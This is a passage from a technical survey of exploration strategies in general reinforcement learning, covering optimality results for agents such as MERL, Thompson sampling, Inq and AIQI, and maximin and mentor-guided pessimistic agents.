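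A machine with two buttons, A and B, illustrates the proof. On a *dull* machine, A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B never gives any. Suppose a deterministic agent with $\gamma=0.9$ is strongly asymptotically optimal. Pressing A forever has value 5, so the agent's value must converge to 5. Whenever the agent starts a run of three presses of B, its value is at most $0.9^3\times 5\approx 3.65$, so it can start only finitely many such runs. Let $T$ be a step after the last one.

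Another machine is identical up to $T$, but after that it rewards B as the original two-button machine does, from the third consecutive press onward. The agent sees the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way and never makes the three consecutive presses that would reveal the difference. The agent's value is at most 5, but pressing B forever would be worth 8.1.

Lattimore and Hutter wrote in their abstract that "no agent" can meet the strong criterion, but their proof covers only deterministic agents, because they define a policy as a function from histories to single actions. The proof also requires the class to contain the second machine for whatever $T$ the agent's behaviour produces. In smaller classes a deterministic agent can succeed, as the optimist does with finitely many deterministic hypotheses. Kim and Lee point out that the theorem also rules out staying within $\varepsilon$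 of the best value, for any $\varepsilon$ below a quarter of the highest possible value.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved two limits on weak asymptotic optimality. First, no computable deterministic policy achieves it in this class. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy never receives a reward there. Second, no deterministic policy at all achieves it if step $k$ has a discount weight of $1/(k(k+1))$. With these weights, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. A reward might appear only after the agent has pressed B from step $t$ to step $2t$, and an agent that keeps running such tests uses a fixed share of its lifetime on them.

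Randomness helps because it removes the fixed date $T$ that the proof builds into the second machine. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores, on average, about 7 times in its first 1,000 steps and 14 times in its first million. It never stops exploring, although its chance of exploring at each step goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues call this the key advantage of random policies.

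Each period of exploration also has to last long enough. If the agent chose to explore with probability $1/t$ independently before each press, three exploratory presses in a row would have a probability of about $1/t^3$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so such runs would eventually stop occurring.

Lattimore and Hutter therefore made their agent explore in bursts. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits the history. At step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a burst of about $\log k$ random actions. Bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. Under geometric discounting, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one in all deterministic computable environments.

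The proof relies on the first fitting hypothesis eventually no longer changing. If following it fell short too often, infinitely many bursts would begin while the agent was falling short. In one of them, the random actions would match the truly best policy for long enough to refute the hypothesis. This can take a very long time. To detect a shortfall of a tenth of the highest possible value with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent may have to match the best policy for 22 steps. With two actions, the chance of that is about one in 4 million per burst. In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts, all of them shorter than 22 steps.

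### Testing the largest disagreement

An agent can learn faster by choosing what to test. MERL, short for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning, tests the policy about which its remaining hypotheses disagree most. Lattimore and colleagues designed it for a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of arbitrary environments, which may involve chance. Given an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it works as follows:

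1. Find the best policy for each surviving hypothesis, and compare the values that all the surviving hypotheses give to each of these policies over the next $d$ steps.
2. If the largest difference is more than $\varepsilon/4$, follow the policy concerned for $d$ steps. Then compare the reward collected with the highest and the lowest forecast.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the best policy for the first surviving hypothesis.
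4. Remove a hypothesis when its accumulated forecasting errors are too large to be due to chance.

The length of a test is $d=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$, or about 67 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Step 3 is safe because the hypotheses then nearly agree about every policy that could be best. Let $\nu$ be the hypothesis the agent uses and $\mu$ the true environment. As long as $\mu$ is among the survivors,

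$$V^{*}_{\mu}\;\approx\;V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\nu}\;\le\;V^{*}_{\nu}\;\approx\;V^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\mu},$$

where $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$ is the best policy for $\nu$. The two approximations hold because $\mu$ and $\nu$ nearly agree about both policies. The agent's choice is therefore nearly optimal even if $\nu$ is false.

Each test in step 2 provides evidence against a false hypothesis. The true value lies between the two forecasts, so at least one of them is wrong by more than $\varepsilon/8$. The agent cannot tell which one, and this is what makes the proof difficult. Lattimore and colleagues showed that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of errors larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

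$$\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. They also gave a class of environments in which no algorithm can have a sample complexity below the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

That class has as many actions as hypotheses, and each hypothesis makes a different action slightly better than the rest. The agent learns almost nothing from testing one action about which of the others is best, and it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials to distinguish a small advantage from luck. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better than MERL across all finite classes.

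The bound is more useful for showing how the number of errors scales than for estimating the number itself. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by about four, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about a thousand. With the constants in the proof, the bound for 11 environments, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$ is about $5\times10^{15}$ errors, compared with the optimist's bound of 460 for 11 deterministic environments.

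Lattimore and colleagues extended MERL to infinite classes whose environments fall into a finite number of groups, each made up of similar environments. The class of all computable environments is not of this kind. No agent has a finite bound for it, so guarantees for this class can only describe what happens in the limit.

### Drawing a hypothesis at random

*Thompson sampling*, which Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores by choosing a hypothesis at random. In Leike and colleagues' version for general environments, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps until the remaining discount weight falls to a set threshold. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a threshold of 1%, the agent draws a new hypothesis every 44 steps. The threshold shrinks towards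 zero as the agent ages, so the intervals slowly lengthen.

Thompson sampling overcomes the dogmatic prior that made AIXI fail. Suppose the three-button machine is generous, but the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to the dogmatic machine, on which every button except A burns out the circuit, and 0.005 each to the generous and harsh machines. The expected-reward maximiser presses A forever. Thompson sampling draws the generous machine once in 200 draws on average, so with 44 steps per draw it presses C after about 8,800 steps and learns that the machine is generous. If the machine were harsh, the same sampling would eventually destroy the circuit.

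Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The posterior settles on hypotheses whose predictions match the true environment along the agent's own path. Because the agent keeps a real chance of following the best policy for each of these hypotheses, their predictions must also match the true environment under those policies. The argument that step 3 of MERL is safe then applies to whichever hypothesis the agent draws.

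Convergence in mean allows serious mistakes to continue forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. To show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, Leike and colleagues use an environment in which one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other starts an unrewarded detour. Infinitely many rival hypotheses predict a reward of 1 at the end of the detour, each starting at a different time. The agent can never refute them all, so it keeps trying the detour. After the first step, turning around would be better by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1 if $\gamma=0.9$, but the agent keeps acting on the hypothesis it sampled. This happens infinitely often, so the gap cannot converge to zero with probability one.

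Cohen and colleagues later described Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open. Neither criterion implies the other, because one limits the probability of mistakes and the other the share of time spent on them.

In a second theorem, Leike and colleagues proved that any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is *recoverable*, which means roughly that the loss in future reward from even the worst past behaviour fades to zero. The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability a very strong assumption because the agent never gets more time to recover. Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence.

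Some hypothesis classes contain their own Bayesian mixture. A designer can give the mixture a prior weight of 0.99, and that weight never changes. An agent with this prior follows the Bayesian policy in 99% of its draws but, unlike AIXI, is still optimal in mean.

### Exploring for information

Thompson sampling never takes an action only to learn from it. On the three-button machine, C is best if the machine is generous and A is best if it is harsh. The agent therefore presses C or A after every draw and never tries B as a cautious test.

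Other agents value information directly. The *information gain* of an experience measures how far it moves the agent's beliefs. If the history grows from $h$ to $h'$, the gain is

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid h')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

If an agent gives equal weight to the generous and harsh machines, it gains 0 bits of information from pressing A, 1 bit from pressing C once, and 1 bit from pressing B three times. Over three steps, an agent that wants only information is therefore indifferent between the safe test and the dangerous one.

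BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, maximises expected reward under the mixture when its hypotheses nearly agree. Otherwise, it enters a phase of pure exploration, in which it maximises expected information gain. Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for classes of stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Leike notes that without this condition, no deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. BayesExp explores the whole class, so it can learn to predict the results of actions it would not choose for their reward.

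The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, by Cohen and colleagues, has no separate phases. It plans *expeditions*, each of which maximises the expected information gain over a fixed number of steps $m$. At every step, it considers expeditions of all lengths, including those it could have started up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

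where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under the mixture. The first term keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. It limits the one-step expedition to a probability of 1/2, each two-step expedition to 1/12 and each three-step expedition to 1/36.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it normally has to choose that expedition at three successive steps, which happens with probability at most $(1/36)^3$, or about one in 47,000. Inq may therefore waste steps on expeditions it doesn't finish. But because it can turn back after any step, it avoids the problem that Thompson sampling has on its detours, and its value stays close to the best attainable once exploration has become rare.

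Cohen and colleagues adjust the universal prior slightly so that it contains a finite amount of uncertainty. The agent then has only a finite amount to learn, so the expected information gain of every expedition goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. If even the most informative plan of a given length would teach the agent almost nothing, its forecasts must be nearly correct for every plan of that length. AIXI's forecasts, by contrast, are guaranteed to become accurate only along the path it takes.

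Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. In 2016, Leike and colleagues had listed as an open question whether any stochastic policy could achieve this.

### Exploring without a model of the environment

All these agents predict observations and rewards with explicit models of the environment. In practice, most reinforcement learning is *model-free*, meaning the program learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. Kim and Lee's Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI) is the first model-free agent proven to become nearly optimal in general reinforcement learning.

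For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action uniformly at random. Because the agent has to wait $H$ steps to find out whether a prediction was right, it uses $N$ separate predictors, with $N\ge H$, each of which predicts only at every $N$-th step. The predictors learn by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does, but their hypotheses are about the agent's future reward.

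AIQI never plans ahead. Once its predictions are accurate, it takes nearly the best action at each step, given how it will behave later. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between its value and the best attainable value, and let $\delta_t$ be how much it could gain by changing only its current action. Kim and Lee show that $\Delta_t$ is at most $\delta_t$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap at the next step, if the next action is one they specify. If $\delta_t$ is always at most $x$, then $\Delta_t$ is at most $x/(1-\gamma)$, or $10x$ for $\gamma=0.9$.

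With suitable settings, the gap eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon>0$ with probability one. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough for the agent to look 66 steps ahead, use 104 predictors, divide the range of returns into 1,000 levels and act at random once in 1,000 steps. Because the agent never stops acting at random, its gap may not shrink to zero. Learning can also be slow. If there are two buttons and only three consecutive presses of B reveal a reward, the agent's random actions alone produce such a run about once in 8 billion steps.

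The theorem assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the hypotheses in each predictor include the true distribution of the agent's future reward. That distribution depends on how the agent will act, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee meet this condition with reflective oracles, idealised devices that let an agent reason about itself. Their proof also covers Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns a model of its own behaviour, as long as it too takes occasional random actions.

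Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimising. AIXI can start from a history that another policy produced and become optimal whenever any policy could. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail to do so, even if it only has to come within a small tolerance of optimal. On the original two-button machine, suppose another player usually presses A and occasionally presses B once before going back to A. In that history, pressing B leads to less reward than pressing A. An agent that knew how the machine worked would keep pressing B, but AIQI would learn to press A because it judges B by what the other player did next.

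### The charge of irrationality

Sunehag and Hutter consider agents with phases of pure exploration, such as MERL and BayesExp, irrational. Suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. The agent is more uncertain about the first option, but testing that option cannot lead to a better choice because even its best case is worse than the second option's worst case. An optimist ignores the first option, whereas an agent that looks for the greatest uncertainty tests it. Sunehag and Hutter argue that MERL tests it too, because MERL looks for the largest difference in value.

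The example doesn't quite fit MERL. Lattimore and colleagues' prose description doesn't restrict which policies the agent tests, but their pseudocode considers only policies that are best under at least one surviving hypothesis. An option worth at most 0.3 is never best in this example, so MERL as specified in the pseudocode would not test it.

A modified example does count against MERL. Suppose that the first option is worth 0 and the second 0.8 under one hypothesis, and that they are worth 0.75 and 0.7 under the other. MERL tests the first option because the forecasts for it differ by 0.75, while those for the second differ by only 0.1. It risks losing 0.8 for a possible gain of 0.05. The optimist takes the second option and, if chance plays no part, can tell just as clearly from the result which hypothesis is true.

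The original example applies more directly to agents that explore for information or at random. Inq has some probability of testing the poor option as long as it expects to learn from doing so. AIQI keeps testing it forever. With two options and the settings above, AIQI picks the poor one at random once in 2,000 steps and loses only about 0.0003 per step on average.

Defenders of these agents can point to proofs that the optimist lacks. MERL's bound holds for every discount factor below 1, but Sunehag and Hutter have proved a matching bound for their optimist only when $\gamma=0$. They conjecture that it also holds for the other discount factors, but expect this to be even harder to prove than MERL's bound, because MERL was designed to make its proof possible. They also suggest replacing BayesExp's exploration phases with optimism, and conjecture a bound for the resulting agent. They cannot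 make a similar conjecture about strong optimality in all computable environments, because the 2011 theorem rules it out for every deterministic optimist.

Kim and Lee proved that a strongly optimal agent's value in the mixture approaches the best value the mixture allows, given the agent's own history. A Bayesian may therefore expect Inq to lose value by exploring early on, but this expected loss goes to zero.

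The charge is much weaker against Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that is best under it. The agent never tests the option worth at most 0.3, because that option is not the best under any hypothesis. The weak axioms even permit each choice at the time of the draw, since they require only that some hypothesis favours it, and the drawn one does. Thompson sampling is harder to defend between draws, because the agent keeps following the same policy even if an observation has already refuted the hypothesis.

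Thompson sampling can also give up too much reward for a small improvement. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward slightly below 1. One of $n$ other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the reliable arm gives 0.95, $n=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The Bayesian agent stays with the reliable arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others on average before it finds the best one, and if it keeps to each draw for 44 steps, it spends about 2,200 steps earning no reward. The optimistic agent also leaves the reliable arm, because under every hypothesis some other arm gives a reward of 1. Sunehag and Hutter's preferred rule therefore avoids tests that cannot lead to a higher reward, but not tests that are very unlikely to.

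The optimist can also miss useful information. Suppose a lock has 1,000 equally likely codes and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent enters the right one. A sheet of paper beside it shows the code, but reading it takes one step without reward. The optimist and Thompson sampling plan as if a single hypothesis were true, and under any single hypothesis the agent already knows the code, so reading the sheet is a wasted step. They try one code after another instead and enter about 500 wrong ones on average. The expected-reward maximiser reads the sheet first because it plans with all the hypotheses at once. An agent that explores for information also has good reason to read it, since the sheet provides about 10 bits and a guess only about 0.01.

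## Guarding against the worst hypothesis

Most of the exploring agents will eventually press button C on the three-button machine, and if the machine is harsh, they get nothing from then on. The maximin agent never takes that risk. It rates each policy by its value under the least favourable hypothesis, so if the true environment is among its hypotheses, its expected reward is at least as high as this worst-case value. An optimistic agent has only an upper limit on its expected reward, and may find out too late how much lower the true value is.

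### Two urns and a set of priors

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has the chosen colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one. No single probability fits these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

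*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) suggests that people know too little about the unknown urn to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the probability of black could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, either bet on the unknown urn is worth $40 in the worst case, while either bet on the known urn is worth $50.

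Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for this rule, published in final form in 1989, keep completeness, transitivity and continuity from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They also require that an option at least as good as another in every state of the world is at least as good overall, and that the agent is not indifferent between all options. Two axioms replace independence. *Certainty independence* requires that mixing a third option into two others preserves their order, but only when the third option is equally good in every state. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

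Full independence is too strong for such an agent because it would rule out the gain from hedging in the urn example. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn. It then wins with probability one half whatever the mix, which raises its worst-case value from $40 to $50.

Preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $P$ of probability distributions such that

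$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{p\in P}\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{p\in P}\mathbb{E}_p[u(g)].$$

The agent's preferences determine $P$ uniquely, but the axioms don't restrict the size of $P$. They allow $P$ to contain a single prior or every possible distribution. For a reinforcement learning agent, each option can be a whole policy, as in the argument for expected reward.

### Reversing the axioms for optimism

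Swapping acceptance and rejection in Sunehag and Hutter's axioms for optimism gives a similar result for bets. Taken literally, the swap would make the agent accept sure losses, so the sign of the payoffs in the last axiom has to change as well. The conditions are then:

1. Every bet is either acceptable or rejectable, and never both.
2. If $x$ is acceptable, then $-x$ is not.
3. If $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, so is $\lambda x+\kappa y$ for any positive $\lambda$ and $\kappa$.
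4. If $x$ pays more than zero in every outcome, it is acceptable.

For a pessimistic agent, the acceptable bets form the convex cone, and the earlier proof gives a set $P$ such that the agent accepts a bet if its expected payoff is positive under every distribution in $P$. The agent that considers every probability from 1/4 to 3/4 possible for the generous machine accepted both $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ as an optimist. It rejects both as a pessimist, because each has an expected payoff of −0.5 at one end of the range. It accepts $(4,-1)$, which has an expected payoff of at least 0.25 across the range.

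These axioms don't quite justify choosing the policy with the highest worst case. The same pessimist values the bet $(1,0)$ at 0.25 and the bet $(0,0.8)$ at 0.20, so the first has the better worst case. But exchanging the second for the first amounts to accepting $(1,-0.8)$, which the agent rejects because its worst-case expected payoff is −0.35. The agent also rejects the reverse exchange, so it would keep whichever bet it already had. The optimist avoids this problem because it always accepts exchanging any other bet for its favourite. A pessimist that must rank all its policies therefore needs something like Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

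### Death or ignorance

AIXI already contains a small maximin rule. Its hypotheses are programs, some of which eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. The mixture of hypotheses may therefore give a history more probability than all its possible continuations combined. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two readings of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies at that point, or it could reflect ignorance, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what happens next for that share of the probability.

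Their example has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Step $t$ has a discount weight of $2^{-t}$. AIXI's usual value function counts only the rewards that arrive, so the two policies "always 1" and "always 2" have the values

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

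On the ignorance reading, the agent considers every way of filling in the missing forecasts. These form a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, which here contains each distribution that gives every event at least as much probability as the hypothesis $\nu$ does. For a non-negative total reward $f$, the worst-case expectation over this set equals the *Choquet integral* of $f$:

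$$\int_0^{\infty}\nu(f\ge b)\,db \;=\; \min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_p[f].$$

The integral adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that $\nu$ firmly assigns to a total of at least $b$. It treats any unassigned probability as leading to the lowest total still possible.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this integral equals AIXI's usual value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. Under these conditions, the worst way to fill in a missing forecast is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. In their example, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. "Always 2" therefore has value $\sum_t 2^{-t}(1+2^{-t})=4/3$, and the agent prefers it to "always 1". Whether the agent takes the dangerous action depends on the reading and on whether the designer lists 0 as a possible reward.

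Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The agent could instead follow Solomonoff and rescale the available predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The example then has no missing probability, and "always 2" is worth 2. AIXI applies the worst case only where forecasts are missing and still averages over its hypotheses, so it doesn't become a maximin agent overall.

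### How caution can stop learning

Sunehag and Hutter's point that an agent has to take risks to learn counts against the maximin agent on the three-button machine, which presses A for ever. But the agent behaves this way only because it takes every probability for the generous machine seriously, including zero. Suppose it can rule out probabilities below 0.4. Testing B is then worth at least

$$0.4\times 8.10+0.6\times 3.65\approx 5.43,$$

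compared with 5 for pressing A and 4 for pressing C. The maximin agent therefore tests B, just like an expected-reward maximiser with a prior of 0.4. It becomes too cautious to do so only if its set includes probabilities below about 0.30.

On this machine, the maximin agent therefore acts on the most pessimistic prior in its set, and it fails in the same ways as an agent with only that prior. If just one of its priors gives a weight of 0.99 to the dogmatic machine, on which every button except A burns out the circuit, the agent never tests B.

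Sunehag and Hutter suggest a hybrid rule that first excludes every action that would be disastrous under some hypothesis and then chooses optimistically among the rest. If the hypotheses are the generous and harsh machines, an agent using this rule excludes C and then tests B, because the best case of 8.10 beats 5. If the dogmatic machine is also a hypothesis, the agent excludes B as well and stays with A. The rule doesn't help if every action might be disastrous. Suppose one of two buttons leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The first stage excludes both buttons, so the agent has to reconsider both.

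### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, leave the exploring to a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, their agent either asks the mentor to choose the action or applies the maximin rule itself. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls how pessimistic the agent is. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. With $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$ for the resulting set, its policy is

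$$\pi^{\beta}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose the agent gives the generous machine a weight of 0.90, the harsh one 0.08 and the dogmatic one 0.02. With $\beta=0.85$, the set contains only the generous machine and the agent presses C. With $\beta=0.95$, it also contains the harsh machine and the agent presses A. A low $\beta$ therefore offers little protection because the agent ignores dangers it considers unlikely.

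To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis about the world from its posterior, and a hypothesis about the mentor's policy from a second posterior based on the mentor's past choices.
2. It calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world, and compares this with the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It defers if the mentor's value is higher by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

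Suppose the agent with $\beta=0.95$ is sure that its mentor would always press C. On a scale from 0 to 1, its own policy of pressing A is worth 0.5. The agent draws the generous machine with probability 0.9, and under that hypothesis the mentor's policy is worth 1. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below the difference of 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent defers with probability $0.9 \times 0.25 \approx 0.23$ at each step. If the machine is generous, the mentor's first press of C rules out the other two hypotheses, and the agent then presses C on its own.

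Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. With probability one,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big)\ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi^{m}$ the mentor's policy. The probability of asking the mentor also goes to zero. Both results require that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards it really receives never fall below some fixed positive level. As long as the mentor's policy looks better, the agent keeps a real chance of following it, so it learns what that policy is worth.

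Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and suppose that the class of hypotheses is rich enough to include programs that can detect it. Then the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ depends on how hard $E$ is to describe. The designer doesn't need to know what $E$ is or be able to define it.

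The proof relies on an environment $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives no reward forever. Leike and Hutter used almost the same construction to paralyse AIXI, by making the first departure from a fixed policy lead to hell, but here it protects the agent. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action, or asks the mentor if all actions are worth zero. The theorem holds only with high probability because a run of misleading observations could push the weight of $\mu$ so low that $\mu_E$ drops out of the set.

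The agent has to be extremely pessimistic. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, limiting the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. If the agent first watches the mentor until the true environment has a weight of 0.9, a $\beta$ of 0.999991 is enough. No fixed $\beta$ covers every event, because each step is unprecedented in some way, even if only because its step number is new. Events that are more complicated to describe have a smaller $c_E$, which weakens the guarantee.

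The theorem applies to unprecedented good events as well as catastrophes, so a very pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause either. It can still do better than its mentor by choosing more wisely among familiar actions. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. However high $\beta$ is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An outside observer therefore eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. With a high $\beta$, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, although the agent's choices brought the observer close to that point. The theorem covers only the last step towards an event, so a mentor also needs to recognise when an agent has brought one close.

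Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long any of this takes, and running the agent is feasible only for very simple classes of hypotheses.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

The pessimistic agent still needs one hypothesis that describes its environment completely. The series of posts *Infra-Bayesianism* aims to remove this requirement, known as realizability, by using credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realizability is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. An exact Markov description would need an astronomical number of states and far more computation than the agent has. But the agent may well be able to learn some regularities. A household robot can use a single probability distribution to predict how its own arm moves, while a credal set may be the best it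 can do for the people around it.

In their framework, the agent chooses an action $a$ in each round, sees an observation $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. It is true if the actual distribution lies in $M(a)$ in every round. Within these limits, the environment may change from round to round and respond to the agent's past behaviour, as if an adversary controlled it. The hypothesis therefore guarantees each action an expected reward of

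$$f^{M}(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)].$$

The best of these guarantees, $\max_a f^{M}(a)$, is the maximin value of $M$. Appel and Kosoy measure regret over $T$ rounds against it:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\max_a f^{M}(a)-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments in which $M$ is true. Researchers who study adversarial environments usually compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid this comparison because, for some robust problems, any agent's regret against it grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

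Several hypotheses can be true at once. One might be that button A gives an average reward of at least 0.5, and another that button C gives an average of at least 0.8, with everything else left open. If both are true, an agent with low regret on each must average close to 0.8 or better, even if the rest of the machine's behaviour follows no pattern the agent can represent. If only the first is true, an average of 0.5 is enough. The agent could then ignore a button that gives a reward of 1 every time without any regret, because no true hypothesis guarantees that reward.

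This standard better answers the objection that maximin agents never try anything new. Suppose the three-button machine gets a fresh circuit after every ten presses but remains the same model. If the generous and harsh models belong to one credal set, the maximin value is 5 per episode, and pressing A forever incurs no regret. If they are separate hypotheses, pressing A forever loses 5 points per episode on a generous machine, whereas a single press of C reveals the model and loses at most 5 points in total. The agent must therefore explore to have low regret on both hypotheses, even though it assumes the worst within each one. This depends on the fresh circuits, because without them no agent could safely find out what C does.

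The designer thus has to decide which uncertainty to put inside a hypothesis and which to put between hypotheses. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implement the first agent of this kind and test it on bandits and on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor anticipates the agent's choice. Their agent allows for both kinds of uncertainty. It can average hypotheses using prior weights, merge them into an unweighted set and take the worst case, or nest the two methods. For example, it might give the generous machine a weight of 0.4 and give 0.6 to a set containing both the generous and the harsh machine. The probability of the generous machine can then be anything from 0.4 to 1, and the agent tests B. How such an agent should update these sets without abandoning its earlier plans is a separate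 problem.

### The price of robustness

To find out how quickly an agent can learn in this setting, Appel and Kosoy adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. It measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it still can't tell the remaining hypotheses apart from its observations. Given the agent's current estimate $\bar M$ of how the environment behaves, a good way of choosing actions either earns about as much as the hypotheses guarantee or produces evidence against those that guarantee more.

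Measuring that evidence requires a distance from the estimate to a hypothesis. The agent can never refute a hypothesis whose credal set contains everything the estimate predicts, so the distance should then be zero, however large the credal set is. Appel and Kosoy therefore use

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu),$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The robust coefficient for a class $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses is

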